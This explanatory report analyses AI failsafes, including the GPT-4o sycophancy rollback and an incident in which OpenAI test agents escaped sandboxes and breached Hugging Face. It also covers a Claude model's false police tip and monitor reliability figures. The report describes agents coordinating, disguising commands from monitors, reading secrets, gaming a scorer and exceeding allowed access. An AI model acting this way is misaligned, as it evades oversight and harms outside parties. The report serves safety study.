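Developers also change models that are already in general use. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a series of small updates could introduce new risks if each one skipped the checks for a full release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in its first year. In April 2025 it released another that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in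 GPT-4o*, reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the probable cause to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

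Before release, automated tests of the update's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who compared it with the old version seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

Testing with more early users would not have solved this, because people generally like agreement. A test that counts approval will score a sycophantic model higher, and a larger sample only increases confidence in the wrong result. The warning came from the only check that did not score the model's behaviour numerically.

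The reversal went as follows:

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished the next day.
- Friday to Sunday: staff watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the behaviour was wrong.
- Late Sunday night: they changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the effect.
- Monday, April 28: they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

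The episode lasted about five days, from when the first users got the update to the end of the rollback, and OpenAI took most of that time to notice the problem. It made sense to change the model's instructions before rolling it back, because new instructions take effect quickly, though they may not correct everything. Moving such a large service to another version takes longer, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Other companies may be faster. One of eight developers that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, examined reported that it could restore an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had held a full emergency drill in the past year. If someone timed the drill, it is better evidence than the company's 12-hour claim.

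OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates. Announcing updates helps with detection, because users who know that the model has changed are more likely to connect odd behaviour with the update.

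### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical software that learns. Normally a manufacturer has to apply again before it makes a significant change to a device. That rule suits a pump better than software that the manufacturer wants to retrain every few months. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

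FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that such a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed criteria and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes affect one another.

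Suppose a hospital uses a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The program's plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners. Each new version would have to find at least 93 percent of bleeds and clear at least 90 percent of healthy scans in a test set not used for training, with no group of patients falling below 90 percent on either measure. If the version passes, the manufacturer releases it and tells the hospitals what has changed. If it fails, the old version stays in use. If the FDA approved the program only for adults, using it on children would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

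The method is strong because the manufacturer sets the limits before it has a new version to sell. OpenAI had to decide whether a tester's unease outweighed good metrics when it already had a finished update waiting, which is a bad time to make such a rule.

The details of the limits matter, though. If the plan compares each version only with the last and allows a loss of one percentage point, ten updates can lose ten points without breaking a rule, so the comparison has to be with the version that the agency approved. Repeated attempts are another weakness. If a bad version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that submits 20 bad versions to independent tests will get at least one through with probability

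1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

A change control plan is harder to write for a chatbot than for a scan reader, because a chatbot has no single intended use and so no short list of measures that describes good performance. A plan written for GPT-4o in early 2025 would probably have approved the April update, since nobody had thought to include sycophancy among the measures. Such plans suit narrower systems better. For the office agent that pays invoices, a plan could allow new supplier formats and new wording in the instructions, require a rerun of a fixed set of difficult invoices, and require separate approval for any new permission.

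### Four ways of learning after release

How much of this control is possible depends on what changes after release, and how often.

| System | What changes | When the developer can test it | What a rollback has to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model | Only the world around it | Before release, and again when conditions change | An earlier release |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, at set times | Before every update | The previous weights |
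| Continual learning | The weights, while the system is in use | At saved checkpoints, so the version in use is always newer than the tested one | The last good checkpoint, without anything learned since |
| Agent with lasting memory | Its notes and files, separately for each user | Before release, but with only a few sample memories | The weights, the instructions and the memory together |

A locked model is the easiest to test but can still become unsafe, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Periodic retraining corrects this but risks the forgetting found in the Bosch study.

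Continual learning reacts fastest, but it removes the pause in which somebody could refuse an update, so an attacker or a faulty sensor can change the system unchecked. A developer can restore the pause by letting one copy learn while a frozen copy does the work. For example, the developer can run a fixed set of tests on the learning copy every night and replace the frozen copy with it only if it passes. The system then reacts a day late, which is acceptable for predicting machine wear but perhaps not for spotting a new type of fraud. Where a day is too long, the developer can let only a small part of the system learn immediately, such as one threshold that must stay between fixed limits.

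When agents have lasting memory, customers who start with the same weights soon have different agents, and no test before release can cover all their histories. Memory can have a large effect. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in the card game *Slay the Spire*, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. OpenAI found that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so generally.

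The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 complicates rollback. If the same kind of memory affects two models so differently, restoring last month's model but keeping this month's notes creates a combination that nobody has tested. A company can reduce the problem by saving the memory at every update, so that it can restore the model and its memory together. It can also record which version wrote each note, so that it can delete a faulty version's notes and keep the rest.

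### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback changes what a system will do next, but it does not undo the effects of advice the system has already given. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but people who quit a job or stopped a treatment because of advice the sycophantic version gave over a long weekend may never hear that OpenAI withdrew it. Developers can at least tell the people affected if they have kept a record of who used which version.

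A faulty version's output can also affect the system after a rollback. The office agent's mistakes may already be in the ledger, where the restored version will treat them as correct. If the developer collects conversations for training, the faulty version's answers may influence later versions. Whoever orders the rollback should mark everything the system has written since the update, keep it out of training, and have someone check the entries that other programs rely on.

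Rolling back also restores the old version's weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. A developer that replaced Astra with Sol because of an unrelated fault would lose part of that resistance, although Sol is also less capable at cyberattacks. Before each release, a developer should check that the fallback version still works with current software and has no flaw that attackers have learned to exploit since it was last in use.

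## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: which safeguards were missing or late

A model can do harm outside the company that built it even if the company never intends to release it. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI built only for internal use accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol contributed. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

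### The warnings and the responses

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives these dates:

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
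| July 4–7 | Heavy use by the agents brought down a shared internal service | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents regained internet access and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
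| July 19 | The security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company | It linked its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies' security teams made contact. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

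### Isolation failed twice

OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, and the agents were not supposed to have contact with one another. But the sandboxes relied on the same internal service, so a flaw in that service could defeat the isolation of many agents at once. OpenAI closed the routes it had found on July 5 and 6. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on July 8.

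The repair removed known flaws but not the agents' tendency to look for new ones. The new round of tests launched tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It would have been safer to start with a few agents in the rebuilt environment and have somebody watch whether they tried to get out. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident.

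With so many agents, even a very good sandbox is likely to fail. Suppose there are 20,000 agents and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

In July, agents also shared what they found. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. A test showing that one agent cannot escape is therefore weak evidence that a large group of communicating agents cannot escape.

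### The monitors were not running

Before the incident, OpenAI used monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The estimate is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized". But the estimate comes from OpenAI, which used its findings from the investigation to help its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour when it reviewed old runs. If the present monitors benefited from that work, OpenAI has partly tested them on the case it tuned them for. It also gives no false-alarm rate. An alert a day before the breach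 would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on the alert two weeks before the breach.

The agents also tried to mislead whatever would read their records, wrongly believing that the test's automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be right, because an accurate log can record a command that does something other than what it appears to do. A monitor should therefore compare what an agent reports with evidence from the systems the agent acts on.

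### Safeguards switched off for the test

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. The agents also lacked both the standing instructions that customers' agents receive and the second model that can review a risky action before it runs.

OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding program. In preliminary experiments, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

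These estimates are encouraging, but even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the intrusion. If the reduction applied equally to every agent, about seven of the 700 attackers would have remained. Those seven might never have organised themselves, but even one might have been enough to carry out the intrusion.

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers, since blocking attacks would have spoiled a measurement of how well the models can attack. That reason doesn't apply to the other safeguards. The test required agents to attack only an assigned target, so a reviewer that allowed those attacks and blocked all others would have left the measurement largely intact.

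### The people who could stop it

In 340 of the incidents that Perez coded, someone had a usable way to stop the system and did not use it. OpenAI was in that position on June 27. Its responders had worked out that agents in the test were using a message board and moving through the internal network, but the company did not pause the test. Pausing a test wastes computing time and causes some delay, but no customer loses a service, so even a small chance of serious harm would have justified a pause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this episode among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

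The people who handled the July outage found clear evidence that agents had taken control of the shared service, but they didn't know how much the agents were communicating, although an internal team had seen some of this communication in May. They repaired the service and let the tests continue. Whoever approved the restart should have been shown the May observations, which is a practical answer to Perez's question of whose knowledge counts.

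On July 19, responders began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If agents can reach a monitor, it may not work the next time.

Completing the shutdown took much longer. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models behind the incident, and on July 25 OpenAI ended training and use of the main model and those derived from it. But on July 29, it found one more version from the family still in use. To stop every copy of a model quickly, a company needs a current list of where the copies are running.

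### No good way to give up

The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

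times as likely as any other to be among those discussed.

Hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. The figure therefore does not show whether agents joined because their tasks were impossible or because they worked for longer. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

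Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they feared.

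Earlier training had encouraged such behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Such probing of surrounding systems became more common over one training run that contributed to the research model.

A test that rewards only answers gives an agent no reason to report that a task is broken. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards agents for recognising an impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In a small experiment, Gemini models took fewer shortcuts once they could report being stuck, which suggests that this training could help. Some of OpenAI's agents left the message board because they judged the activity unethical. Agents like these could give an early warning if they were also able to alert a person.

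### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training and now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement also covers all other tool use. This closes the gap that left the July tests unmonitored.

The company is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

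OpenAI's new 30-minute rule requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show that a severe alert is false. In June, on-call staff considered whether they needed to stop the test and decided that they did not. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it, because their own investigation had found that the alert was real.

The rule would also have saved hours on July 19. It allows up to 30 minutes to page staff and 30 more for their check, so a pause would have been due by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that OpenAI would have treated the alert as severe and that people would have followed the rule. Pilots have an equally clear rule for abandoning unstable landings, and they mostly do not follow it.

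OpenAI therefore plans to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. It is building tools to find and halt tests by type of task or agent, and eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. Internal tests are a good place to begin because a false alarm there does not disrupt services such as hospitals or payroll.

Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts already acts without waiting for a person. This saves the 30 minutes, but only when the classifier detects the attempt.

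### A false tip to the police

Some harmful actions don't look like an escape. On July 18, the day before OpenAI's alert, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Any list of forbidden actions can leave out a harmful one. A monitor that looks for escapes would probably have missed the tip too, because the model was allowed on the internet.

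The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police first learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The spam filter limited the harm, and Anthropic had no part in that.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case and others on October 9, including some on US government websites. Claude had also run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than its earlier security incidents. It attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked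 around an obstacle when it could not complete a task as given. OpenAI's agents also worked around obstacles, on a far larger scale.

Anthropic notified the agencies involved, began changing its training and cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations. It will restore access only after confirming that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a better condition for restarting than OpenAI's in early July, when OpenAI repaired the shared service and resumed testing without knowing whether it would notice another escape.

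### What outsiders could not check

Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. This is a serious omission because, without the original wording, outsiders cannot tell whether the agents ignored a clear limit or never received one. The hundredfold improvement OpenAI estimated came partly from better standing instructions, and the shutdown experiments showed how much a model's behaviour can depend on a few sentences. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's technical report contains no code and no real examples of the agents' messages, whereas Hugging Face's report included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI did quote some messages in a shorter account published the same day.

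The independent review does not fill the most important gaps. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the agreed scope left out the earlier training incidents, the company's own investigation and its planned reforms. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

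Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of why people failed to stop them. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed its estimate that current monitors would have raised an alert earlier, or explained the June 27 decision. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the early signs.

The Decoder reports that METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. For now, state officials may learn more about this incident than researchers can. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about it, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents.

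## How a developer can show that a failsafe is adequate

An attorney general can use a subpoena to find out why a failsafe failed, but customers, regulators and the developer's own staff need to know beforehand whether it is likely to work. They can choose from several standards, the oldest of which is numerical.

### Integrity levels

Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries, sort failsafes into four safety integrity levels. If a failsafe has to act no more than about once a year, its level depends on its average probability of failure on demand. The last column below gives the number of test demands in a row that the failsafe would have to pass to support each level with 95 percent confidence, calculated with the rule of three.

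| Integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30,000 |

A company uses the risk to work out which level its failsafe needs. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once a year and the company can accept one accident in 200 years. The failsafe may then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, a failure probability of 0.005, which is level 2.

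Few shutdown valves ever face 300 real demands, so engineers usually calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. A stuck valve can go unnoticed until someone needs it, so staff also run a proof test at fixed intervals to find hidden faults. If such faults arise at a rate λ and a test every *T* finds and repairs them all, each one lasts half an interval on average, and

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2.

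The same formula applies to a monitor that can switch off without anyone noticing. If this happens once every two years, the monitor will be off about 2 percent of the time with monthly checks and 0.07 percent with daily checks.

A proof test does little about the cases that a learned monitor has missed since installation. If the monitor catches 90 percent of dangerous runs when it is on, switching from monthly to daily checks reduces its total failure probability only from about 12 percent to 10. The standards call such built-in errors systematic faults, and deal with them mainly through rules on how engineers specify, build, review and change a system. Those rules assume that a reviewer can read the design, which isn't possible when the design is a file of weights. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 or above.

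Anthropic's monitor for coding agents shows how far a learned monitor is from the higher levels. It caught all 37 simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which would support level 1 for attacks of that kind. But it missed 9 percent of 187 subtler attacks, so its true miss rate for those could be as high as 13 percent, too high even for level 1. When demands on a failsafe are frequent, the standards instead limit dangerous failures per hour, and level 1 allows at most one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A monitor that misses one dangerous run a day fails about 4,000 times as often as level 1 allows.

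A failsafe's independence matters as much as its reliability figure. Under IEC 61511, a company may assume that a control system not built to the standard prevents at most nine accidents in ten, however reliable it seems. A similar cap would be sensible for a learned monitor. At the highest safety integrity level, IEC 61508 also calls for assessors from a separate organisation.

Developers should not count an agent's own willingness to stop as an independent safeguard, because the component that has to obey a stop request is the same one whose misbehaviour makes the request necessary. Claude Fable 5 ignored at most 0.3 percent of genuine stop requests when it could check who had sent them. That rate looks like level 2, but the tests interrupted agents that were mostly doing ordinary work.

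An agent that adapts changes what its failsafe must handle. The standards require engineers to assess every modification and redo any earlier work it affects, but they cannot do this each time an agent saves a note for its own later use. A company can keep the failsafe outside the agent so that the agent's changes to itself do not alter it, but a more capable agent may still produce situations that the earlier tests did not cover.

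### What testing cannot establish

In 1993 two papers explained why testing alone can't establish very small failure rates. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software held to the aircraft standard of about one failure in a billion hours. Testing it would take more than a century, even with 1,000 copies running at once. Redundancy doesn't remove the need for such long tests. If three versions of a program each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three should fail together only once in a billion hours. But to confirm that the failures are independent, testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which again means waiting for very rare failures.

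Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much confidence a clean record should give. If someone knows nothing about a system except that it has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is about

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is only 50 percent. To be 99 percent sure of the next 1,000, the tester needs 99,000 hours without a failure. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a design simple enough to analyse.

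Time is less of an obstacle for AI developers than for NASA, because they can run very large numbers of sessions in parallel. But those sessions may not represent the conditions the failsafe will face. A model may recognise a test, an attacker looks for the worst case instead of an average one, and developers must start counting sessions again after each update. The METR tester who attacked Anthropic's monitoring found an approach that succeeded nearly every time, and an average recall of 93 percent offers little protection against that approach.

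### A safety case, and how it can mislead

When tests are not enough, safety engineers write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A short safety case for the office agent might read as follows.

- **Claim:** wrong payments can't exceed $5,000 before a person notices.
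- **Argument:** the bank refuses any payment that would take the day's total above $5,000, the agent can't change that limit, and a clerk checks the account every morning.
- **Evidence:** the bank's written confirmation, 20 test payments over the limit that the bank refused, a list of the people who can change the limit, and the clerk's signed log.

The format makes it easier to see how the claim could be false even though all the evidence is genuine. If the clerk does not work at weekends, the agent can lose $15,000 between Friday's check and Monday's. If the agent also has a company card, the bank's limit does not cover everything it can spend.

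A reader who finds each step convincing may also overestimate the strength of a long argument. If a case depends on ten independent steps and each has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰).

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, in part because those involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. An AI developer can easily make the same assumption about a new model if its earlier models caused no disaster.

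OpenAI has adopted one remedy. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, someone outside the group that wrote the safety case must then look for flaws in its argument and write a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, which the training team has to answer. This is a good rule, but a dissenter who depends on the same managers may hold back, and any dissenter can only challenge evidence that the company has collected.

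Long (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Safety engineers, Long explains, begin by drawing a boundary around the system and listing the conditions in which it will operate. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with the risks outside it, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things that nobody at the company controls. An agent that can start other agents and use outside services has no obvious boundary, and a general-purpose model has no short list of operating conditions. Long argues that engineers who try to apply their methods to advanced AI soon run into unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work.

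The objection is strong against a claim such as "this model is safe", but much weaker against the claim about $5,000, because that claim would hold for any agent that can spend money only through the bank. Developers can therefore make convincing safety cases for particular limits long before they can make one for a model's general behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

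### What the companies call sufficient

The large developers have each published a framework that ties safeguards to what a model can do. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 8, 2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of April 17, 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (adopted in April 2025).

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
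| What calls for stronger safeguards | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by a misaligned model, one for automated research | "Critical" levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks | "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability |
| What is enough | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely | Remaining risk at an "acceptable level", with a safety case at the critical levels | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
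| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate governance function" | The company's leaders, on the advice of an internal group |
| What has to wait | Development and deployment, but only in two situations that depend on competitors | Outside release and, for risks from AI research and misalignment, high-risk internal use | Deployment at High, and further development at Critical |

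Some of the thresholds contain numbers. Anthropic, for example, would count its research as automated if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. But none of the three companies gives a number for what counts as adequate, so the people who decide must interpret words like "strong", "acceptable" and "sufficiently" for themselves.

A threshold also protects nobody if the developer misjudges the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without monitoring because the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A safer rule would be to monitor every new model and let staff reduce the monitoring once they have evidence that less is enough.

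### What the companies have loosened and tightened

Anthropic made the largest change. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe as a commitment to pause. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

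Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate its research if the company has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors at that level have shown that they have strong safeguards. If a rival is about as capable and less careful, which may well be the most common situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees this as replacing hard barriers to release with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable, though he prefers that it do so openly rather than silently. The person who led the rewrite replies, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had let people think it was more binding than it was. Both points are fair, and they suggest that outsiders should put little weight on any promise the company can change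 before having to keep it.

Smaller changes have loosened some requirements and tightened others. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. In July the company stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive the complete reports, and now requires that at least 200 employees receive them.

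Google added lower "tracked" levels to its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, so some safeguards now apply earlier. But an older version, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), named three councils as examples of the bodies that would approve a response plan, while the current version mentions only "appropriate" bodies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judges the update an improvement overall but finds the governance section thin and the framework too dependent on internal judgment.

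Google may also consider that other companies' models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if two companies each cite the other's model, both can lower their standards while each claims to have added little risk. Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on this kind of comparison.

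OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023. In September it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, including those under the EU AI Act.

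### When a running model has to stop

Perez's complaint that few legal instruments provide properly for stopping a system in operation also applies to most of what these frameworks contain. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, found conditions for halting development plans in eight companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But a company that halts its plans for the next model can leave the current one running. Google's process allows the company to revise a safety case after release if incidents show that the case was wrong, and to send the revision back for review. The process sets no deadline for this and no condition under which the model must go offline in the meantime.

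OpenAI's newer rules go further, at least for models in training. Bu reports that under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The heads of research and safety and the chief scientist review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on a safety case if somebody finds a flaw that could invalidate that case, such as a new security hole.

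The company has since built a system to carry this out. Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The most capable research models also stop producing output if Control Room becomes unavailable, like a valve that closes when the power fails. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take three more actions in 35 seconds, compared with 360 in the hour that OpenAI's staff have to answer and check an alert. But the 35 seconds exclude the time it takes to notice the problem and decide to stop the model.

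OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after monitors caught one of them using a configuration error to get limited internet access. After a similar discovery in July, it had resumed testing within days. Perez's complaint is therefore out of date for OpenAI's research models. For models that customers already use, none of the three companies has published a comparable rule specifying what evidence would require a shutdown and how fast it must happen.

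### Checks from outside

Red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat a safeguard, is good at finding flaws but can't easily show that none remain. OpenAI has teams of its models try to escape from their test environments. These tests are easy to repeat after every change, but they reveal only the flaws those models can find, and the environment may later have to contain a stronger model. Anthropic has set a useful target for its own red team, which is to become better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. The company can measure this by giving both groups the same safeguards and comparing what they find.

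A drill tests the people as well as the software. Aviation regulators require the maker of a large airliner to show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. In a similar drill for the office agent, the developer might plant a harmless duplicate payment at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when the usual engineer is on holiday, and record how long it takes to raise the alert, reach a person, stop the agent and confirm with the bank that no payments are still being processed. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised the company's first framework for including "safety drills". Drills are most useful when the developer publishes the times, including the slow ones.

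Auditors can check whether a company followed its procedures or whether its conclusions are right. Anthropic commissions a review of its procedures about once a year, but a company could pass such a review every time and still reach the wrong conclusion. Anthropic must get a full outside review of its reasoning only if a model can automate the company's research and the public version of the report leaves out important information, although the trust can ask for one at any time. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not be groups that depend entirely on AI companies for their income. These conditions are stricter than those in an ordinary audit contract. But Anthropic asks for the reviewers' comments within 30 days of sharing the report and does not yet promise to wait for them before it decides. The six companies that have promised the White House to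 hire outside auditors by the end of December will also have to choose whether those auditors should check their procedures or their conclusions.

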